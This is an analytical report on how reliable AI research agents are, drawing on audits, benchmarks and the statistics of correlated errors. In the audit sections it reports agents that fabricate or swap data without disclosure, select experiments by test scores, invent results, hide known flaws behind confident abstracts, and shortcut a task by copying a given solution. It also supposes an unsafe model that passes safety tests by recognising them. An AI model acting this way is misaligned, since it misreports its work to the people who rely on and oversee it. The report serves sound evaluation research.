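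*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) found that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to computing raised to the power 0.73. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) put the exponent at about 0.50. Since computing grows roughly with parameters times text, each exponent also determines how much text to use. With a thousand times more computing, the first law multiplies parameters by about 155 and text by about 6.5, while the second multiplies both by about 32.

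| Scaling law | Exponent | Increase in parameters | Increase in training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 0.50 | 32 times | 32 times |

DeepMind tested its law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla trained on over four times as much text and performed better. Developers who had followed the 2020 law had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they used.

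Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the gap came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. The learning rate should fall towards the end of a run, but the OpenAI team had used the same schedule for runs of different lengths. Later studies point to other causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the gap to how the OpenAI team counted parameters. The team left out the table that converts words into numbers, which makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

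Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 law in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then removed the gap step by step. They counted the computation in the model's last layer, shortened a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and tuned the training settings for each model size. The learning-rate schedule was not essential. The corrected runs, which also used small models, gave an exponent close to 0.50.

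The 2020 experiments were misleading because their errors varied with model size, not simply because they were small. This tilted the fitted line, and even a small tilt matters over a long extrapolation. The exponents differ by 0.23, so the recommended numbers of parameters diverge by a factor of about 1.7 when compute grows tenfold and almost 5 when it grows a thousandfold.

In other cases the effect itself changes with model size. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Many papers claim that another optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers after carefully tuning each one, including AdamW. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times faster than AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times faster at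 1.2 billion.

The saving in computing fell from 29% to 9%. If the speed advantage kept shrinking at the same rate, another twelvefold increase in size would reduce the saving to between 2% and 3%. The trend may not continue, but an agent that tested only the smallest model would not detect it at all. Some of the earlier claims were also too high because they relied on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW, which is another example of the weak-rival problem. Similarly, in alignment research, a method that agents developed on small models did not carry over to a production model.

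### Whether small experiments are enough

Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on how often results from small experiments hold at larger scale. If they usually do, agents that choose better small experiments could greatly speed up research without more hardware. Some forecasters consider a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems keep improving AI software on a fixed stock of processors. But if the important findings appear only in very large runs, the number of those runs a company can afford limits progress, however good its agents are at choosing small ones.

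The best evidence for the optimistic side comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well AI models choose experiments. Its eight research tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and *TasteVal* used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

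Each model was scored by a multiplier that measured how much computing it saved compared with the best expert. If the expert needed 20 GPU-hours to reach a result and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

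The quality of the final result improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models match the experts is therefore improving faster than their ability to surpass them.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model. The model's probability that better choice of experiments alone could drive runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that the skill grows as fast in frontier research as it does on their tasks. They call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

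There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. Companies develop their leading models on far more than one GPU and run many experiments in parallel. The TasteVal tasks also have quick, precise scores, which real projects often lack. And the tasks may not demand much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to classify 540 of the AI models' official submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. It found none among the human submissions either, so the comparison is little help in judging whether AI models or humans would be better at inventing something.

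The models were also less careful about random variation than the best human experts. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest humans began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. On a real project, such a model could scale up a change that only looked better in a small run by chance.

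To see how much the clean scores mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn removed all scores and the data behind them from four of the tasks. The models knew only that somebody would grade the final result. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the scores.

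When they had no score, both models almost always built their own test. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the graders to use. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its results on that part often predicted its final score poorly.

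## What audits of AI research agents have found

Since 2025, several groups have audited research agents by giving them whole projects and comparing the finished reports with the code, the logs or a known answer. All the audits found errors that someone reading only the report would miss. Estimates of how common these errors are differ, partly because the groups tested different models and assigned different kinds of work.

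### An invented task

An auditor who gives an agent a well-known data set can't tell whether the agent worked out the answer or recalled it from its model's training data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) avoids this problem by using an invented task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The agent had to develop a program that predicts the labels and write a paper about it.

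The team checked two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, training on the test data, reporting only the more favorable of two metrics, and using test scores to decide which experiment to publish.

Agent Laboratory took the first four benchmarks from a randomly ordered list of 20 in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. It did not favour easy ones. The AI Scientist favoured easy benchmarks when its instructions included the best previous score on each. It took 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it had those scores, compared with 18% when it did not.

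To detect training on test data, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that has learned the rule perfectly then scores 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels. Neither system trained on them. But four of The AI Scientist's 20 runs scored between 97% and 100%, because the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with made-up data. It did this in five runs, and Agent Laboratory did it in two. In the log for one run, Agent Laboratory gave faster prototyping as the reason. Researchers often prototype on small data sets, but Agent Laboratory didn't mention the change in either of its two papers, and The AI Scientist sometimes left it out of its papers too.

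The systems did not pick flattering metrics either. The team invented two equally valid ways of weighting accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one came out lower. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions listed first. The AI Scientist reported some other measure instead of these two in 40% of its runs.

The clearest fault was choosing experiments by their test scores. The team took five experiments from one project, whose rankings were the same on the training, validation and test data, and then reversed the order of the test scores. A system that ignores test scores would still choose the same experiment.

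| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

When the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results almost half the time. When a system uses test scores to choose an experiment, the score it publishes tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

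Luo and colleagues also measured how easily a reviewer could find these faults. For each fault, they gave a language model 200 projects, half of them faulty, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each. With only the finished paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would be faulty. The team planted some of the faults by hand, including data leaks, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

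This audit covered two systems running on older models, so its percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Selection by test score, however, came from the systems' design. Both systems showed test scores to the component that chose between experiments, and a better model would not automatically ignore them.

### Eight hundred runs and 45 kinds of failure

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) did a much larger audit with newer models in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned 100 published papers from seven scientific fields into research questions. They told the agent what scientists knew before the paper and which problem remained open, but not how the paper solved it. The agent then had to get from a hypothesis to a finished report. Thirty tasks had a score to improve, and the other 70 were open-ended. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted every task once,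 for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps.

Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge with access to the code, data and logs then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs and found an average of 16 per run. In the most common pattern, which the judge found in 82.5% of runs, the agent noted a severe flaw during its own review and delivered the result without fixing it.

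One agent forecasting how much energy a building needs for heating and cooling reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the network had learned almost nothing. Its R² was 0.076, and the agent itself had noted that values above 0.6 are typical. In the review section, the agent called its main finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract opened with the 22.4%, so any agent that retrieves only the abstract would miss the flaw.

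In 72.1% of runs, the code differed from the method described in the report. In 69.0%, the agent used a test that its idea could hardly fail, for example one on artificial data that it had generated with the idea already built in. Fei and colleagues point out that the agent's own files usually contained the evidence against a claim, so the agent could have found it by comparing those files with the report.

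In 190 runs (23.8%), a small early error spread and spoiled the final result. The judge suspected the same in another 134 runs but was less sure. In one case the agent had to calculate the typical error of five-day forecasts by the weather model Aurora, which predict the height of a pressure level in the atmosphere. The data listed longitude before latitude, and the agent's program crashed. The agent repaired the numerator of its formula but not the denominator, which still used the 121 latitudes instead of the 240 longitudes. This made every result too large by a factor of

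√(240 / 121) ≈ 1.41

The incomplete repair stopped the crash but left a silent mistake, so the agent reported an error of 37.9 metres when the correct figure was about 26.9. Its comparison between Aurora and a rival model was still correct because both figures were too large by the same factor.

The strongest models invented less evidence, but they were no better at limiting their claims to what their work supported. The table compares Claude Opus 4.8, which had the fewest failures overall, with two other models. Each model attempted 100 tasks, so the figures are also percentages.

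| Failure | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented results | 3 | 36 | 6 |
| Invented sources or data of unknown origin | 17 | 25 | 61 |
| Early error that spread | 14 | 28 | 24 |
| Conclusion that the method does not support | 80 | 77 | 73 |
| Exaggerated findings or hidden failures | 86 | 80 | 69 |
| Severe flaw noted but not fixed | 84 | 92 | 87 |

### How far to trust the judge

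All these figures depend on the judge, an agent running Claude Opus 5. Experts labelled 50 of the runs, and the judge's agreement with their labels was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts reached 0.85 among themselves after five rounds of refining the categories. A model that read only the transcript reached 0.53, so access to the code and data helped a great deal. The experts had not found about 15% of the failures the judge reported.

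The judge also had a quota of 25 to 40 separate problems per run. A checking program normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28 problems, or with fewer than three about the agent's review of its own work. After a rejection, the judge had to find at least five more problems than before. These quotas encourage the judge to report minor problems in a good run, so the rates are probably too high. The quotas may also make strong and weak models look more alike than they are.

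The 82.5% figure needs particular caution. The judge had to count a flaw that the agent named but did not fix as a problem, so the figure may include agents that were only being open about a limitation. Fei and colleagues rate this group of patterns as less reliable and do not report the judge's agreement with experts for each pattern. The study also has no human comparison, and many published papers list serious limitations without changing their conclusions. The figures for invented results are probably more reliable, because a judge can check the logs to see whether any program produced a given number.

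### Physics and simulation

Audits that check results against a known answer depend less on a judge's opinion of what counts as a flaw. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested CMBAgent, a system for astrophysics research, on 18 tasks. In 14 of them, the system had to use CAMB, a standard program that predicts the properties of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. The score was zero if the system produced no usable output. Otherwise, it was the accuracy of the settings multiplied by the accuracy of the numbers.

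| System, all with the same small model | Mean score | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | about 0 | no usable output (91% of trials) |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 0.15 | mostly correct settings, wrong numbers (47%) |
| CMBAgent with the documentation | 0.85 | correct |

The model alone usually failed visibly. With the agent software, it produced output in most trials, but most of that output was wrong. With the documentation, nearly all the lost points came from two tasks. On one of these, the agent left out one setting in most trials, which made the numbers wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The documentation did not explain the units for that task, and the agent did not notice that the numbers were far from plausible.

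The other four tasks required research-style estimates, and the agent attempted each task five times. Its largest estimate of the mass of dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 was about 800 times its smallest. In three of the five trials, the agent estimated a physically unreasonable concentration for the dark matter and reported it as valid.

On a supernova task, the agent estimated the expansion rate of the universe from data that cannot determine it without a separate measurement of distance. Rawat and Flek criticise the agent for treating the expansion rate as an unknown, but they told it to in their prompt. They have a stronger case in criticising it for not warning that the result reflected its starting assumptions rather than the data. The study used GPT-4o-mini, which was already old by 2026, so the scores are out of date.

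*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on harder work. Agents were given 30 physics papers and had to write code from scratch to reproduce the published numbers, which experts at Peking University had already reproduced. The best agent, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. No agent scored above 90% on every measure for any task.

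Many of the faulty programs ran without an error message. In a task about laser pulses, the agent did not reorder the data before a Fourier transform. This moved the pulse 500 femtoseconds, outside the time range the program displayed, so the output was almost zero. In a nuclear physics task, an agent replaced the paper's equations with a simpler one. The total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei came out reasonably well, and someone who checked only the binding energies would have accepted the program. But the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, and the tolerance was 0.5 million.

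Agents also made up data when a simulation crashed or ran too slowly. They filled the output files with fixed values or values from a simple formula, although the instructions prohibited this. Qiu and colleagues think the agents gradually lost track of the instructions during long runs.

Many agent failures, however, are easy to see. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), 12 models operated professional scientific software, mostly by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 73.7% on 146 tasks. Of the 1,100 runs that fell short of full marks, 667 delivered no result, usually because the agent ran out of steps, and 400 delivered a result with wrong content. But four of the strongest models left out the result in only 1% to 25% of their runs, compared with 60% to 78% for five weaker ones. As models improve, a failed run seems more likely to end with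 a wrong answer than with no answer, as in the CMBAgent results.

Claude Opus 5 made a silent error while reconstructing a molecule from a drawing. It misread part of the drawing and gave the arrangement around one atom the wrong handedness. It checked the structure by converting it to another file format and back and by recalculating the chemical formula, but it didn't compare the result with the drawing, so the error remained through every conversion. On another chemistry task, the same model checked its reading of a table against the source's column headings and footnotes and got all 17 rows right. The two runs took almost the same number of steps.

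### A pipeline with its own auditors

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, built auditing into the research. Their agents re-examined 324 papers that use natural experiments, which are events, such as a change in the law, that affect some companies but not others. For each paper, the agents rebuilt the data where necessary and tried to reproduce the main estimate. They then re-estimated it under every combination of several reasonable analysis choices, typically 192 in all. No agent checked its own work, and an auditing agent had to finalize the list of choices before any agent saw an alternative result.

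In the first round, auditors of the code for these combinations reported 67 critical and 371 serious problems. By the last round, no critical problems were open, but 108 serious ones remained in 69 papers, about a fifth of the total. Separate reviews of the rebuilt data ended with 167 fixable gaps in 115 papers. Without the auditors, the pipeline would have kept the critical errors. The open findings are not silent errors, because the audit records list them. It is unknown how many errors the auditors missed, and both the agents and the auditors ran on two closely related models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

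Missed errors could affect the study's main result, which is that on average only 25% of the combinations gave an effect in the published direction with a *p*-value below 0.10. A finding can score low because it is fragile or because an agent rebuilt the data incorrectly. The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates. Their success rate was 83% when they found the original authors' data or code (15 of 18 papers) and 39% when they did not. Authors who share their files may also do more careful research, but the size of the gap suggests missing information caused many of the failures. Among the claims the agents reproduced, 41% of the combinations supported the published finding.

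### What separates reliable from unreliable work

A model can do very well on one kind of task and badly on another. In *OSWorld-Science*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 96% in biology but about 44% in chemistry, where it still did better than every other model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the two linguistics tasks and about 69% in both medical imaging and geoscience, but about 6% in chemistry.

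Many of the chemistry failures were visible. The GPT models often wrote a file of placeholders and ran out of steps before filling it in.

An important factor in agents' success is whether the task contains all the necessary information. The papers in PRBench often left out details such as starting values or when to stop a calculation, and agents filled these gaps with common choices that did not always fit. The best evidence is that adding CMBAgent's documentation raised the score from 0.15 to 0.85 with the same model. The finance agents also succeeded more often when they had the authors' files.

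Another difference is how easily the agent can check its answer against something independent. A physicist can test a formula on a simple case with a known solution, or compare a program's intermediate values with known limits. The agents in PRBench rarely did this, even when their output was clearly strange. The checks on the misread molecule were not independent, because they all started from the same mistake.

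Who decides what counts as success also matters. Qiu and colleagues told the agent which results to reproduce and compared them with verified values, so a wrong number lowered the score. In most of the tasks that Fei and colleagues set, the agent itself chose the measure, the test data and the wording of the conclusion, and then reviewed its own work. The judge rated the agent's measure as not fitting the research question in 68.1% of all runs. In the honesty study, deciding whether the 1,000 graded answers measure honesty takes judgement, unlike calculating their average, which is well defined.

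Having someone else set the score does not solve the problem if the agent can get a good score without doing the research. In one such task, the agent had to train a program to solve equations from examples. The instructions included the exact solution to one equation, so the agent copied it without opening the training data and achieved an error close to zero.

None of these audits varied all three features separately with a current model, so the features' relative importance is unclear. A direct test would give one model the same problem in two forms, first as a fully specified calculation and then as the open research question behind it.

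## Why repeated checks can share the same error

Research results often have correlated errors, meaning errors that tend to occur together, because they share a model, a data set, a method or an assumption. The three civil war papers, for example, used the same filled-in data. The agents that audited the finance study ran on models closely related to the ones that had done the research. If both sets of models tend to misread the same kind of table, the auditors will approve the mistake.

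Replication removes errors that differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose ten agents repeat the honesty study, each with its own questions and graders. One agent's unlucky sample or careless grader will probably not affect the other nine. But if all ten use the same judge model, and that model rates polite answers as more honest than they are, all ten scores will be too high. Their close agreement will also make the result look well established.

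### The effective number of checks

Let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors of any two checks. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical, as when someone reruns the same faulty script on the same computer. If each of *n* checks has an error with variance *σ*², the average of the *n* errors has a variance of

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

With independent checks this is *σ*²/*n*, so the correlated checks are as precise as a smaller number of independent ones:

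effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten checks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent checks.

| Number of checks | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

The effective number of independent checks never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however many checks a laboratory adds. At a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5, going from ten checks to a hundred adds the equivalent of less than 0.2 independent checks. Keeping ten checks and lowering the correlation to 0.1 adds 3.4.

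The formula applies to averages, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it is exact only if all the checks have the same error variance. A laboratory also has to know *ρ*, and measuring it requires cases with known right answers.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items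 they all agreed on.

Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct, but people disagreed about many items, so some of these errors are defensible readings. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

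A shared assumption can weaken a body of evidence even more than one would expect from these figures. Suppose a laboratory runs ten studies to test whether a model is safe. The model passes each study with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is not, and it passes all ten. Each pass is three times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the studies are independent, these ratios multiply, so ten passes are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely for a safe model.

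Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model cannot tell a test from real use, and that there is a 10% chance this is false. If it is false, an unsafe model can behave well whenever it recognises a test, so each study passes with probability 0.9 whatever the truth. A safe model still passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. For an unsafe model the probability is

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.000005 + 0.034868 ≈ 0.0349

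The evidence now favours safety by only about 10 to 1. Nearly all of the unsafe model's chance of passing comes from the case in which the assumption is false. For *n* studies that all pass, the ratio is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/3ⁿ)

| Studies passed | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9.998 |

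More studies shrink the term 0.9/3ⁿ towards zero but leave the 0.1 unchanged, so the ratio can never reach 10. A laboratory that began with even odds would be about 91% sure that the model is safe after ten such studies, and running thousands more would barely change that figure.

A single study that does not rely on the assumption would help more. If it has the same pass rates and the model passes, it triples the ratio to about 30 to 1. The laboratory could also test the assumption itself. If the results lowered the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the limit would rise from 10 to 100. The limit depends entirely on this probability, which is usually a judgement, so an overall safety assessment should state it.

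Further agreement between checks can even lower confidence in their result. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine a Roman pot that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A test for British clay is positive 70% of the time for British pots and 30% for Italian ones. But 1% of pots from either country contain an additive that makes the test positive 90% of the time. After five positive results in a row, the probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95%. After twenty, it is only about 62%, because an ordinary British pot would almost never test positive twenty times in a row, while a pot with the additive would do so about 12% of the time.

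In the safety example, confidence levels off instead of falling because the pass rate is 0.9 both when the model is safe and when the assumption is false. But if a test is known to be noisy, a long run of perfect results is a reason to examine the test.

### Errors shared by different models

Checks can share the same error even when they use models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

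Some questions have a tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

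Forecasting errors can be even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1.

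Panels of models can be useful even when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. It still outperformed every individual judge.

A lower correlation does not always mean many fewer missed errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, both accept

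*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%, while halving each checker's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, the share rose slightly. A laboratory may therefore do better with an accurate checker from the same family than with a less accurate one from a different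 family.

### Repeated runs of one coding agent

The simplest way to check an agent is to run it again. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 real software bugs and ran each model five times on each bug. The agent had to submit a patch (a code change), and the project's own tests showed whether it worked.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Bugs with five wrong patches |
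|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 failed on 56% of its runs. If the runs had been independent, with the same chance of failure on every bug, all five runs would have failed on about three bugs. Instead, all five failed on 19. For most bugs, the five runs either all succeeded or all failed.

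One bug was in a Python library for astronomy, which silently converted certain data when a user added them to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude misread the task and added a warning about the conversion instead. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all five of its own.

Mehta calls such wrong patches "nearly identical", but they are more alike in approach than in text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the textual overlap between wrong patches for the same bug averaged 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model, compared with 0.01 for patches to different bugs. Their measured similarity in meaning was 0.80 to 0.91, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for different bugs. This comparison favors Mehta's claim, because any two attempts at the same bug will probably change the same part of the program. The astronomy example is better evidence of a repeated misunderstanding.

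Different models also failed on the same bugs. GPT-5 consistently failed on 19 bugs and Llama 4 on 33, and the overlap Mehta reports implies that 17 bugs were common to both. Chance alone would give about 12 or 13, since Llama 4 failed so often. All the models failed on the same eight bugs in every run. Mehta attributes the shared failures to bug reports whose obvious reading points away from the real fix. But on 16 bugs, only one model failed consistently, so a second model would sometimes have helped.

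Agreement between runs is weak evidence that a result is correct, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it every time. When runs disagree, the researcher knows that at least one is wrong and can investigate. Agreement rules out large random errors but not a shared misreading. Asking GPT-5 to explain its understanding of a bug before editing the code raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

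Mehta's study covers only 50 Python bugs and one simple agent program. The project's tests can also be incomplete, so some patches that passed may still be wrong.

### When errors do average out

Other evidence suggests that repetition should work better on long, difficult tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave reasoning models the same questions at least 30 times and divided their error into two parts:

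error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, so a model that always chooses the same wrong option has only bias. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average, and it makes up most of the error when a model picks a different option each time. The tests covered science and general knowledge questions, software bugs, and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations.

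Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be partly because harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy.

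One test with a single model, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged groups of up to 32 answers to each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, but the bias stayed the same.

The share of squared error that comes from bias therefore corresponds to *ρ*. If 40% of a model's squared error is bias and 60% is variance, averaging ten answers leaves 40% + 6% = 46% of the original error. This reduces the error by a factor of about 2.2, which matches the effective number for ten checks with a correlation of 0.4. Even when most of a model's error is variance, averaging more answers soon brings little further improvement because the bias remains.

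These results are compatible with Mehta's, partly because the two studies count failures differently. Mehta asked whether a patch passed all the project's tests, while Hägele and colleagues scored each test separately. Suppose a project has five tests and each of five patches fails a different one. All five patches are wrong, so Mehta would count a consistent failure. But each test passes four times out of five, which gives an error of 0.20, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance. By Hägele and colleagues' measure, 80% of the error is therefore inconsistent.

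Run length may also matter. In Mehta's data, consistent failures were more common when runs were short, although the correlation was weak (−0.26). GPT-5 took only about ten steps per run. An agent that settles on a wrong reading early may finish quickly and make the same mistake each time, while a longer run gives it more chances to make different mistakes.

*The Hot Mess of AI* is good news for laboratories that can repeat long tasks and average the results, but not every result can be averaged. A laboratory can average ten estimates of an honesty score, but not ten experimental designs, and averaging cannot undo an action that an agent has already taken. Hägele and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025 on tasks with clear right answers. They expect bias to matter more where developers have trained a model towards the wrong objective. A proxy that differs from what researchers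 care about creates a similar problem, since every run that optimises it can be wrong in the same direction.

### How errors return through the literature

Checks run months or years apart can share errors from published research, because later agents read the same papers and later models train on them. Researchers also publish successful experiments more often than failed ones, which makes the literature one-sided. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines the null result gap as the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or replicate.

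In psychology, a large project replicated about 36% of 100 studies. If papers present 92% of hypotheses as successful, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan argues that an AI research system can widen this gap in three stages. Its search finds supportive papers more easily than failed replications, its summary leaves out caveats, and its automatic reviewer rates confident, novel claims more highly. Chauhan assigns each stage a multiplier and multiplies the three together.

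| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology studies that replicated | 36% of 100 | measured |
| Gap in psychology | 0.56 | rough estimate |
| Gap in drug discovery | 0.60 | rough estimate |
| Gap in cancer biology | 0.35 | rough estimate |
| Multipliers for search, summary and review | 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 | assumed |
| Combined amplification | 2.18 | product of the assumed multipliers |

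With lower assumed multipliers, the combined figure is 1.52 or 1.33. Nobody has measured any of these multipliers in a working AI research system. The product also cannot be a real gap between two shares, because 0.56 × 2.18 is about 1.22 and such a gap cannot exceed 1, which is why Chauhan calls it an index. The argument that the three biases act in the same direction is more convincing than the number.

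Chauhan uses ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while, to illustrate how repeated checks can share the same error. Many early experiments supported the theory, but in 2016 a large replication across many laboratories found little evidence for it. An agent that retrieves only the early papers could propose a new treatment based on ego depletion and cite every source correctly. Ten agents could do the same, but their agreement would provide no evidence beyond those early papers.

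In tests, individual tools often miss corrections. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns, and none of the reports mentioned these problems. In another study, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem cell articles in their answers.

Agents' own reports can join the literature. If one agent publishes a false claim, a second cites it as background, and a third counts both papers as support, the claim starts to look independently confirmed. Chauhan calls this replication laundering. An archive where agents retrieve each other's work makes this easy, though Chauhan presents the full cycle as a risk rather than an observed event. One safeguard is to keep generated reports out of search results until a person has audited them.

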